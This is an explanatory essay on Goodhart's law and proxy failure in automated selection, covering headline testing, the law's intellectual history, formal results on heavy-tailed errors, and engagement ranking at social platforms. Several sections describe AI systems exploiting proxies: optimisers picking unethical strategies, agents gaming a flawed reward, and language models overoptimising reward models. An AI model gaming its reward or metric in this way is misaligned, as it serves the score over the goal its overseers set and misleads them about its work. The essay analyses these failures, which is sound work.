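# Goodhart's law in automated selection: how proxy metrics such as engagement and profit are exploited, and what happens over many generations

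## What is a proxy metric, and what does it mean to select on one?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to school exams, hospital statistics, academic citations and the training of artificial intelligence. In the best-known cases, somebody knows about the target and works towards it. The same thing can happen without anyone doing so, through a process that scores a set of candidates, keeps and copies the high scorers, and repeats, without a person reviewing each case.

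### Two headlines

A *goal* is what the people running a selection process want, whether or not they can measure it. For example, the people who run a local news site may want readers to learn something they needed to know. They can't easily measure that, because they would have to phone readers and ask. So they count clicks, which are easy to measure and are somewhat related to usefulness. Clicks are their *proxy metric*, or proxy for short, which is a quantity they measure and use in place of the goal.

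A news site has two headlines for a story about a bus route: "Route 14 drops its hospital stop from Monday" and "The bus change that has commuters furious". A program shows each headline to 1,000 visitors. Suppose 40 people click the plain headline and 60 click the angry one. The program then deletes the plain headline and shows the angry one to everybody. *Selection* means keeping or copying some candidates rather than others according to a score. This is *automated selection* because no editor looks at the result. Whoever or whatever assigns the score is the *evaluator*. Here the evaluator is a program that counts clicks, but it could also be an editor, or a language model that gives each headline a mark out of ten.

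The program can also make an altered copy of the winner, test the two against each other, keep the better one and repeat. Each round of variation, scoring and copying is a *generation*, and the next generation starts from its survivors. Traits that pass from a winner to its copies are *heritable*. A headline's wording is heritable, but the luck of having run on a busy afternoon is not. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the score determines which versions are kept. Keeping the best of 10,000 headlines applies heavier pressure than keeping the best of two. Heavier pressure tends to pull a proxy further from its goal, mostly for statistical reasons.

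The angry headline probably won because it leaves out the route number. Passengers on every other route have to click to find out whether the story is about their bus, and most of them learn that it isn't. The missing number is an *exploit*, which is a feature that raises the proxy without serving the goal. A feature counts as an exploit whether or not anyone intended it.

Clicks can still be a sensible thing to count. If the plain headline had run against "Changes to local services", it would probably have won, and for a good reason, because hospital patients would have seen that the story was for them. But the evaluator's only input is the number of clicks, so it gives a headline with sixty clicks the same score in both cases.

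### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the 1975 paper, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published. British officials had found a fairly steady statistical relation between the amount of money in the economy (the money stock), incomes and interest rates, and they hoped to control the money stock by moving interest rates. The relation broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people rely on it to control something, wording he used again in an article on the European Central Bank (Goodhart, 2006). This claim is narrower than the modern slogan because it describes only a tendency and concerns a correlation in economic data rather than a score of someone's performance.

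Goodhart does not seem to have considered his law a major result. Radix UK's *Big data* reports his remark that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of serious articles. *goodharts law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be his own but whose only visible source is a repost on a central-banking blog, attributes the law's spread to other people and to its simplicity. The rival Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relations estimated under one policy need not hold under another because people adapt, was harder to present. The same account adds that people who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may let manipulation pass when they notice it so that they can claim a success. On the news site, a manager who promised the board more clicks would have little reason to ask where they came from.

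The American psychologist Donald Campbell has a fair claim to have stated the idea before Goodhart. The usual citation for *Campbell's law* is a 1979 paper, but Jeff Rodamar has argued that versions of it go back to 1969. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In the standard example, teachers who teach to the test make the scores less informative and the teaching worse. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the process as well as to the measure, while Goodhart's covers only the measure. The news site would suffer both if reporters began to pick stories for how well they tease readers.

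Steven Kerr's essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", also from 1975, became a classic of management writing. It criticises organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another, as when a university hopes for good teaching but promotes its staff on publications. The university has chosen the wrong thing to reward, even though its count of publications may be as accurate after ten years as on the first day.

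The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law, in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had put it in nearly the same words a year earlier. Her example was degree classes. The more everybody expects an upper second, the less you can learn from the grade about the differences between students. That can happen without any cheating, even if all the students really do work harder. Her version is the most general of the four because it leaves out monetary policy and statistics. It also leaves out the word "tend", which makes it too strong, since plenty of measures are still of some use after they become targets.

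### Gaming, and selection without intent

Goodhart, Campbell, Kerr and Strathern were writing about institutions full of people, who can find out what is being measured and adjust their behavior to it. This is usually called *gaming*. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from Hanoi. In 1902, French officials there feared plague and paid a reward for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent per tail instead, and residents brought in thousands. Then rats without tails appeared in the city, perhaps because catchers were releasing them to breed, and some residents started farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

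People can also game a metric less brazenly, and without being dishonest. In a commentary on the 2024 article, Mihnea Moldoveanu describes a salesperson whose commission is 10% on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on everything above that. She expects to sell $4 million in the year. If she spreads the sales evenly across the four quarters, she earns $400,000. If she closes them all in a single quarter, she earns $650,000. Her employer then pays $250,000 more for the same sales, and its revenue is less even.

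Now suppose the news site's writers have never heard of the click test and write every headline as helpfully as they can. Even so, one headline in ten is vague, leaving out the detail that tells readers whether the story concerns them. The program pairs headlines at random and uses the winners as templates for the next day's headlines. If a vague headline beats a plain one 70% of the time, 13.6% of the headlines are vague after one round, about half after six, and about 85% after ten. The numbers are invented, but the direction follows from the setup. Vague headlines spread without any change in the writers' intentions because the program discards a larger share of the plain headlines than of the vague ones.

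This is *selection without intent*. It happens whenever candidates differ, the differences affect their scores, and copying preserves the differences. The person who wrote a headline doesn't have to be dishonest or have any beliefs about the metric. Nobody has to predict that vague headlines will get more clicks, as long as a few are vague by accident, because the program acts on clicks that have already happened.

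Animals can exploit a proxy without intending to. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males. The red comes from carotenoid pigments, and biologists often consider it a reliable sign of health. John and colleagues point to male birds with feather structures that make the plumage look more colourful without extra pigment. Males that happened to look redder mated more, and their sons inherited the feathers.

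The difference between deliberate gaming and selection without intent matters most when somebody tries to fix the problem. A site that suspects its writers of gaming can keep the metric secret, punish the worst offenders or hire more scrupulous people. None of these works against selection without intent, because there is nobody to punish or keep the metric secret from. Real cases often combine the two, as when a writer notices which of her headlines survive and writes more like them without asking why.

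### The case for a single mechanism

John and colleagues think that gaming and selection without intent are the same phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. They credit machine learning research with making it clear that this failure can happen without anyone trying to cheat, since a program that searches for high scores will produce it unaided. In their terms, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* based on a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a market or a population of peahens. The agents can be teachers, videos or embryos, and need not be conscious or even active.

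They argue that a pressure towards failure arises whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some causes of a high proxy are at least partly independent of the goal. The bus story has all the relevant kinds of cause. Naming the hospital stop raises both clicks and usefulness, while hiding the route number raises only clicks. A headline that gives the whole story, including which bus to take instead, helps readers so well that they don't need to click. Selection on clicks favours the first two features equally, if they raise clicks equally, and works against the third. The mechanism is the same whether a writer deliberately looks for ways to raise clicks without helping readers or a program finds them by chance.

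John and colleagues think the regulator can seldom avoid proxies by aiming at the goal directly, for reasons that also apply to the news site. Its managers cannot observe what readers learn. They cannot foresee every headline that anyone will write, so a proxy that works on today's headlines may fail on next year's. And to choose consistently between any two headlines, they need to rank them, which in practice means reducing everything to one number. That number is still a proxy, even if it combines many measures, such as clicks, reading time and complaints.

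By "failure," John and colleagues mean a divergence between proxy and goal, often only a partial one, and they distinguish the pressure to diverge from the divergence itself. The pressure does not always make a proxy useless. What produces a high score may be so closely tied to the goal that nobody can fake the score. Scores can also inflate and still carry information, as grades may when everyone's go up but the better students stay ahead. Selection can also act on the regulator, the part of the system that sets the proxy. A company whose internal targets drift too far from what is profitable will go bankrupt, and managers who know this have a reason to keep the targets in line with profit. John and colleagues expect the failure to last longer and go further where regulators face few such constraints, as in some public institutions.

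The paper acknowledges the main gaps in its argument. Nobody has rigorously tested its hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to failure, and it has no formal model that covers all its cases. It offers a well-stated analogy, with conditions, that helps readers see where to look for trouble but not how much to expect.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with twenty commentaries. In one of them, the biologist Peter Nonacs disputes what seems to be the clearest example of a failed proxy, runaway sexual selection. Peahens prefer long, bright tails, so peacocks evolve longer and brighter ones, which end up making the males less healthy. The tail has failed if it is a proxy for health, but Nonacs argues that health was never the goal. In evolutionary terms, a peahen "wants" grandchildren, and she gets many from a son whose splendid tail attracts mates but none from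 a healthy, drab son who attracts no mates. He concludes that the tail is an accurate proxy for that goal.

John and colleagues largely concede the point about the individual peahen, but deny that there is one correct goal. They imagine a second island where predators catch any peacock with an above-average tail, so the runaway never starts. Other things being equal, those birds waste less energy and do better on average. Whether the tail counts as a success for the peahen or a failure for the population therefore depends on whose goal is meant. This seems right, but accepting it is a real concession, since in nature there is often no fact that settles whose goal counts. The problem is smaller where people run the selection, because they can state what they want, but they do have to state it. If the owners of the news site only ever cared about advertising income, then the angry headline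 achieved their goal, whatever readers think of it.

Jonathan Bartlett makes a more basic objection, that the article equates choosing an action with selecting a trait. A person can take a step that is useless now because it will help later, whereas natural selection acts only on what works at present. John and colleagues answer that they meant a functional equivalence, not an identity. That answer is good enough for their main claim, because both processes push up the proxy and neither automatically protects the goal. But Bartlett is right that the two processes differ in which exploits they can reach. A salesperson can plan a fraud that reduces her sales for a year before it raises them, but a program that keeps whichever headline did better this afternoon can reach an exploit that starts with a loss only by luck.

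Several commentators had also used "proxy failure" for measures that were poor from the beginning, so John and colleagues distinguished two kinds of failure in their reply. In *open* failure, the proxy is bad for reasons unrelated to anyone optimising it. In *closed* failure, the optimising makes it worse. Kerr's university, which counts publications and hopes for teaching, is mostly an open case, while Goodhart's money statistics are a closed one. Relying more heavily on the proxy may still do some good in an open failure, if the proxy is at least loosely connected to the goal, but it tends to make a closed failure worse.

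## Why does stronger selection separate a proxy from its goal?

Suppose the news site tests ten headlines for each story and keeps the one with the most clicks. It then switches to testing 10,000, written by a language model. This increases the selection pressure without changing the readers, the goal or the evaluator. Whether readers gain or lose depends on what makes people click besides usefulness.

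### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can separate from its goal.

- *Regressional*: a top scorer usually has both merit and a favourable error, so selecting for the score also selects for error. The most-clicked of 10,000 headlines is probably a good one that also ran at a lucky moment.
- *Extremal*: at extreme scores, the proxy and the goal may no longer have the relation they had among ordinary candidates. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit predicts damage well on most days and badly in a hurricane.
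- *Causal*: somebody acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between score and goal. Moving a link to where readers' thumbs rest raises clicks without making the story more useful.
- *Adversarial*: other people with their own aims respond to the metric. A publicist who knows about the click test sends in press releases with teasing headlines.

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, so they can occur in a fully automated process that nobody is trying to game. Causal failure requires an intervention, and adversarial failure requires a second party, such as the rat farmers of Hanoi. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together. They consider regressional failure unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the top scorers. The simplest case shows that this is less serious than it sounds.

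### The best of 10 and the best of 10,000

Suppose each headline has a goal value G, for how useful it is, and an error E, for everything else that affects its clicks. Its score is M = G + E. G and E are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since G and E vary equally, a high score is on average half usefulness and half error, so a headline that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2.

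The best of 10 headlines has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected goal value of 1.09. The best of 10,000 has an expected score of 5.45 and an expected goal value of 2.72. The gap between score and goal value grows from 1.09 to about 2.72, so a manager who reads the score as a measure of usefulness now overestimates it by more. But she was right to ask for 10,000, because the chosen headline is also two and a half times as useful as before.

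Stronger selection can keep improving the goal even when the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero among the very top scorers. The correlation shrinks because their scores are too close together to tell them apart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern *benign*.

Now suppose that one headline in 1,000 contains an exploit, such as a false hint that the reader's own bus is affected, which adds 6 to the score and subtracts 3 from the goal value. If a site tests ten headlines per story, the exploit will appear in about one story in a hundred, and the winner's average goal value falls only from 1.09 to 1.05. If it tests 10,000, about ten will contain the exploit, and one of them will nearly always win, with a score of about 8.1 and a goal value of about -1.9. An average headline has a goal value of 0, so the site would serve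 its readers better by picking one at random.

| Headlines tested | Winner's goal value without the exploit | Chance that at least one headline has the exploit | Winner's goal value when the exploit exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | about 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | about 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | about -0.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | about -1.9 |

Stronger selection did harm because it made finding the exploit nearly certain. The exploit itself is no more common or harmful in the large test than in the small one. If the site had spread the same 10,000 headlines over 1,000 stories, ten for each, it would still have found about ten exploits, but they would have spoiled only about ten of the 1,000 stories.

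As a rule of thumb, an exploit found in one candidate in 1,000 is likely to appear once there are nearly 1,000 candidates. A candidate with the exploit then wins if its bonus is larger than the lead the best honest candidate would otherwise have. In this example that lead stays small, because testing a thousand times as many honest headlines raises the best score by only about 3.3 points.

Checking the proxy against the goal on ordinary headlines would give almost no warning, because the exploit lowers the correlation between score and goal value across all headlines only from 0.71 to 0.69. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal. Clicks are a decent guide to usefulness for almost all headlines except the highest-scoring ones, and the program picks its winner from those.

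### When unethical strategies look more profitable

An exploit doesn't have to add as much as 6 points. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) studies an AI system that picks the business strategy with the highest estimated return, adjusted for risk. One example is setting insurance prices for individual customers, where exploiting their psychology or their reluctance to shop around may be profitable. In the paper, a strategy is unethical if customers, regulators or others might punish it with fines or boycotts once they understood it. The estimated return leaves out the expected cost of that punishment. So if ethical and unethical strategies are equally good on average once everything is counted, the unethical ones look better by the amount left out.

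Beale and colleagues measure the effect with an *unethical odds ratio*, which is the odds that the chosen strategy is unethical divided by the odds that a randomly picked one is. If 5% of the available strategies are unethical and the ratio is 10, the system will choose an unethical one about 35% of the time.

When returns follow a normal distribution, the probability of choosing an unethical strategy approaches certainty as the number of strategies grows, however rare the unethical strategies are and however small their apparent advantage. This happens because the highest values in a normal sample get closer together as the sample grows, until even a small advantage decides which strategy ranks first.

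If returns are fat-tailed, so that a few strategies do far better than all the others, the gaps between the top strategies stay wide and the ratio levels off at a value that depends on how fat the tails are and how much more unethical returns vary than ethical ones. In one of the paper's cases, the ratio is about 1.4 when unethical returns vary 5% more and about 17 when they vary 50% more.

The paper describes its model as deliberately oversimplified. It treats the returns of different strategies as independent and assumes the unethical share stays fixed as the list of strategies gets longer. Its definition of "unethical" is economic, so a strategy that harms people who never find out would not count. The result concerns how often the system makes an unethical choice, not how much damage follows. An owner could still come out ahead if the strategy brings in more than the eventual fine. Even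 with these limits, the principle establishes that a small share of bad options gives little protection when the search is large, the returns have thin tails and the score leaves out the reason the options are bad.

### Errors with heavy tails

Fat tails limit the damage in that model because ethical and unethical strategies share them. They are much more harmful when only the error has them. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has heavy tails, so the richest person may own more than the next hundred put together, while the tallest person in a town is seldom much taller than the second tallest because adult height has light tails.

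Suppose celebrities occasionally share one of the news site's headlines, more or less at random, and each share brings a million clicks. The most-clicked headline of the year will almost certainly be one that a celebrity shared, and it will be about as useful as the average headline.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and has a heavy enough tail, and that the goal's tail is clearly lighter. Then, as the required score rises, the expected goal value of the candidates that reach it falls back to the average for unselected candidates. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value instead rises without limit, as in the first version of the headline example.

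*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how the goal changes as selection gets stronger. In one case, the goal lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy's error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection strengthens, the goal value of the selected candidates first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection. Past a certain point, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates. This happens because a poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score threshold, and under a power law, errors that exceed a high level tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Among the candidates that reach the threshold, the worst therefore tend to exceed it by the most.

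El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. In their strong case, if the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, however, their rough formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 keeps the score informative down to about the best candidate in 50 billion. Whether a correlation is high enough therefore depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is hard to see in an ordinary sample.

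The effect of stronger selection depends on whether the error's tail is heavier than the goal's. When both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between proxy and goal approaches 1 among the top scores. An extreme score is then more likely to come from extreme merit than from extreme luck. This could be true for an investor who funds start-ups, if a few of them are worth thousands of times more than the rest.

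### Errors that depend on the goal

In the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, the goal returns to its unselected average. It cannot fall lower if the error is independent of merit, because a candidate with more merit is then always at least as likely to pass as one with less, so those that pass are on average no worse than the whole group. For selection to do worse than a random choice, the error has to favour bad candidates. The exploit did this by giving 6 extra points to the same headlines that lost 3 points of usefulness.

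El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that stronger selection on a proxy can lower the expected goal value without limit. In their example, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tails are heavier where the goal value is lower. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another case, in which candidates with low goal values tend to have large errors. There, the expected goal value falls towards its minimum as selection gets stronger. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a large error is then a more reliable sign of a low goal value.

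Stronger selection can also lower the expected goal value when goal and error are jointly normal. Each extra point of score then changes the expected goal value by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. In the headline example, this fraction is one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = -1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected goal value by a quarter of a point.

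Strong selection can separate a proxy from its goal even when the proxy's error is unbiased, meaning that it averages zero at every goal value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates with a goal value between -1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre candidates, because very large errors are more common than very large goal values. As selection gets stronger, the goal eventually stops improving.

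El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to want whatever the system has shown before. The test used to choose an algorithm modeled the user's original taste correctly but underestimated this drift. Test scores and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the winner scored 61,099 on the test but delivered a true value of 986, while the best candidate would have delivered 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. The simulation does show how a test on fixed data can miss a problem that the algorithm creates after release.

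There is little evidence about which kind of error real scores have. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, programs that learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. They looked at the scores of 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and also searched for strings with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous.

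Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that selecting hard on such scores eventually makes answers worse. This should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, since answers that earn an undeserved high score may tend to be bad in other ways too. That explanation fits the finding, but they measured the tails of the scores rather than of the errors, and they used models that are small by current standards.

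Their paper's main theorem concerns a common precaution in training language models, which is to penalize a model for moving away from the one that training started from. If the score has heavy tails, a model can get an enormous average score by giving a few vastly overrated answers and leaving the rest almost unchanged. The penalty and the gain in real quality are then both close to zero.

### Things that the score leaves out

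A proxy can also fail without any measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world where several good things draw on the same limited resources. The proxy measures some of these things perfectly and leaves out the others.

In their example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

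Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and quality, the total rises at first and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy, revenue plus quality, is then 10 and can still grow, so the system continues. It stops with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The total is then about 14.1, so the designers are worse off than at the start.

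Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the system can trade whatever remains of it for a little more of a measured one. A second theorem gives conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. One condition is *compactness*, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or something bad. The other is that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall low enough to bring total value below that level.

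The shared resource can also be time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an intermediate step or go on to the final goal. After reaching the goal, it has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get any more reward. The proxy gives a large reward for the final goal, but it also mistakenly gives a twentieth of that reward for time spent at the intermediate step. Although this mistake looks minor, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay at the intermediate step for good and never reach the final goal again.

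In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Neth accepts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for the second. In his example, we care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit us to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Maximising only happiness, the proxy, gives about 4.25 units of it and no beauty, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, but it shows only that maximising the proxy would be ruinous if beauty could fall far enough, which the lower limit of zero prevents.

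Neth thinks compactness is also too demanding because it rules out any scale of value with a worst possible outcome. Proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible outcome includes more than the minimum of at least one unmeasured thing. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds if we now have more than the minimum of some unmeasured thing, and every feasible world with only the minimum of it would be worse than the present one. In that case, maximising the proxy leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

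Given the first theorem, Actual Balance leads to that conclusion in a single step, so a sceptic could say that Neth has assumed most of what he wanted to prove. But his condition is more practical than compactness because people can judge whether it holds. A university department that counts publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for all of them being trivial. If the answer is no, the department should not maximise the count indefinitely. Neth adds that this is a claim about the long run. He does not say how soon the damage begins, and in the short run the proxy may do good.

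### When is it safe to select harder?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point lies. The argument builds on the papers by El-Mhamdi and his co-authors. The outcome of stronger selection depends on the tail of the error, which is the difference between score and goal. People use a proxy because they cannot write down the goal, so they cannot work out that tail in advance. The paper concludes that the harmful outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems and that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise.

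The first part of this seems right, at least for anyone who has only the scores to go on. The second part is weaker, because not knowing the shape of a tail is no reason to assume the worst one, and the theorems cover only a handful of distributions. Maier and colleagues give a reason for pessimism, which is that human preferences have many dimensions and a proxy leaves most of them unconstrained. That makes exploits likely to exist, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much they add to the score, and the main example depended on both.

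Stronger selection is fairly safe when the errors are modest and unrelated to merit, as when several conscientious judges mark the same essays and differ a little at random. It is also safe when maximising the proxy leads to the best outcome. Neth describes a case in which the proxy measures only one of two good things, but a unit of that one takes the same resources to produce as a unit of the other and is worth twice as much.

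Stronger selection is unsafe when something other than merit can add a lot to the score, especially at the goal's expense, or when the score omits something that people value and that competes for the same money, time or attention. A good record under weak selection is poor evidence that these problems are absent. After a hundred stories with ten headlines each, the news site would have published the exploit about once, and an editor could easily have put it down to bad luck. The manager would learn more by first testing 10,000 headlines on each of a few stories and reading the winners herself. That would cover one round of selection, but not what happens once the winners become templates for the next.

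## What happened when platforms ranked content by engagement?

Every time somebody opens a social media app, a program scores the posts that could appear in the feed and selects the highest-scoring ones to show. The score is largely a forecast of *engagement*, meaning anything users do that the platform can record, such as clicking, watching, commenting or sharing.

### From predictions to a feed

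Suppose the local news site posts its bus story on Facebook, once with the plain headline and once with the angry one. When a reader opens the app, a program gathers candidate posts, including recent ones from her friends and from pages she follows, and often some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely she is to like, comment on or share each post. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. It then records what she does, which helps train the next version of the model.

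Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking program in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's program reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

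A post's rank can depend as much on the weights as on the predictions. In 2018 Facebook counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction such as the angry face as 5, and a substantial comment as 30. Suppose the model gives the plain bus post a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a comment, for an expected score of 0.16 points. It gives the angry post a 4% chance of a like, a 2% chance of an angry face and a 1% chance of a comment, for an expected score of 0.44. The angry post ranks higher in the feed, but the plain post would have ranked higher if every action had counted as one point.

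On a feed, people rather than programs copy the winning posts. A site's editor games the ranking by checking how many readers each version reached and writing the next headline accordingly. Selection also happens without anyone intending it, because writers who never look at the numbers may keep their style but lose their audience, and some will stop posting.

In a 2021 article in *Science Advances*, William Brady and colleagues studied whether likes and shares teach people to express moral outrage online. They used a classifier to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares for outrage tended to express more of it afterwards, although twice as much feedback on one day predicted only about 2% or 3% more outrage on the next. Because a big news story could raise both the feedback and the outrage, the team also ran two experiments,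 with 240 participants in total, on a simulated platform where the researchers controlled the feedback. Participants again shifted towards the posts that earned rewards. On Twitter, users in ideologically extreme networks responded less to feedback, perhaps because outrage was already normal there.

### Why people may engage with what they don't want

When users spend longer on a platform, its managers tend to infer that they like it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this inference can fail even if the managers care only about users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been fine if it had held salad.

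Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences represent what the user really wants. After each post, System 2 wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. Each post appeals to System 1 with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next one without making a decision. She leaves when System 2 has had enough and System 1 doesn't react. Every post also takes time she could have spent on something else.

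On average, a user's System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) posts, and her System 1 adds another p/(1 − p) after that. Suppose each wanted post is worth 2 units to her and every post, wanted or not, takes 1 unit of time.

| Feed | Posts she wants | Extra posts on impulse | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile (higher q) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| More compulsive (higher p) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
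| More compulsive still | 10 | 19 | 29 | -9 |

Making a feed more worthwhile can lengthen a user's session from 11 posts to 19, and so can making it more compulsive. A platform that tests new designs by session length would rate both changes equally, even though the first nearly doubles the value of her visit and the second nearly eliminates it. If the platform keeps making the feed more compulsive, visiting becomes worse for her than staying away. She foresees this through deliberate judgment (System 2), so she stops opening the app. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then collapses, which would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

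The model is a theory of how engagement and welfare can diverge, and it doesn't estimate how often they do. It also assumes that people's reflective preferences are their real ones, but people can enjoy something on impulse and disown it later because they think they should have been reading a book. Even so, the model shows that a platform would need to find out whether users stayed because they wanted more or because they didn't stop.

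### YouTube's three proxies

YouTube's early recommendations relied on clicks, according to a 2021 post on its official blog by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at the company. A click showed that a title and thumbnail looked promising, but not that the video matched them. In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time, the number of minutes people spent watching. Goodrow wrote that views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more out of the site.

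"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations", a 2016 paper by Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, reports that ranking by click rate often promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish. The engineers therefore weighted each clicked video by the time the user spent watching it, so that the model's output approximated the expected watch time from showing a video. A video with a misleading thumbnail then gained little from clicks if viewers left after five seconds.

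Ranking by watch time removed one exploit but left others. A long video can get more minutes than a better short one, and people can watch for an hour and regret it. YouTube later asked samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only videos they rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Since most viewers never fill in a survey, the company trained a model to predict how they would have answered, and checked its predictions against real answers held back from training.

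The surveys brought the score closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues call System 2. But the ranking program now used predicted survey answers, which can be wrong, and the surveys included only people willing to respond. This account comes from YouTube, and outsiders can't use it to check whether viewers ended up better off.

Many critics blamed the recommendations for leading viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme political videos. As Milli and colleagues recount, later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These findings weaken the simplest version of the charge, but a recommendation could still have introduced viewers to the channels they subscribed to.

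### Facebook's points

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted to show more posts that friends and family would discuss and fewer videos and articles that people consumed passively. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The change seemed at first to be an honest attempt to replace a poor proxy with a better one.

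Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents in 2021, and *The Wall Street Journal* published a series based on them that September. The documents included the point system, which also adjusted points for how close the two users were. They also suggested that the company made the change partly because staff were worried that people were commenting and posting less. In practice, interactions counted as "meaningful" if they earned points, so an argument between cousins could score higher than a photograph that everybody liked.

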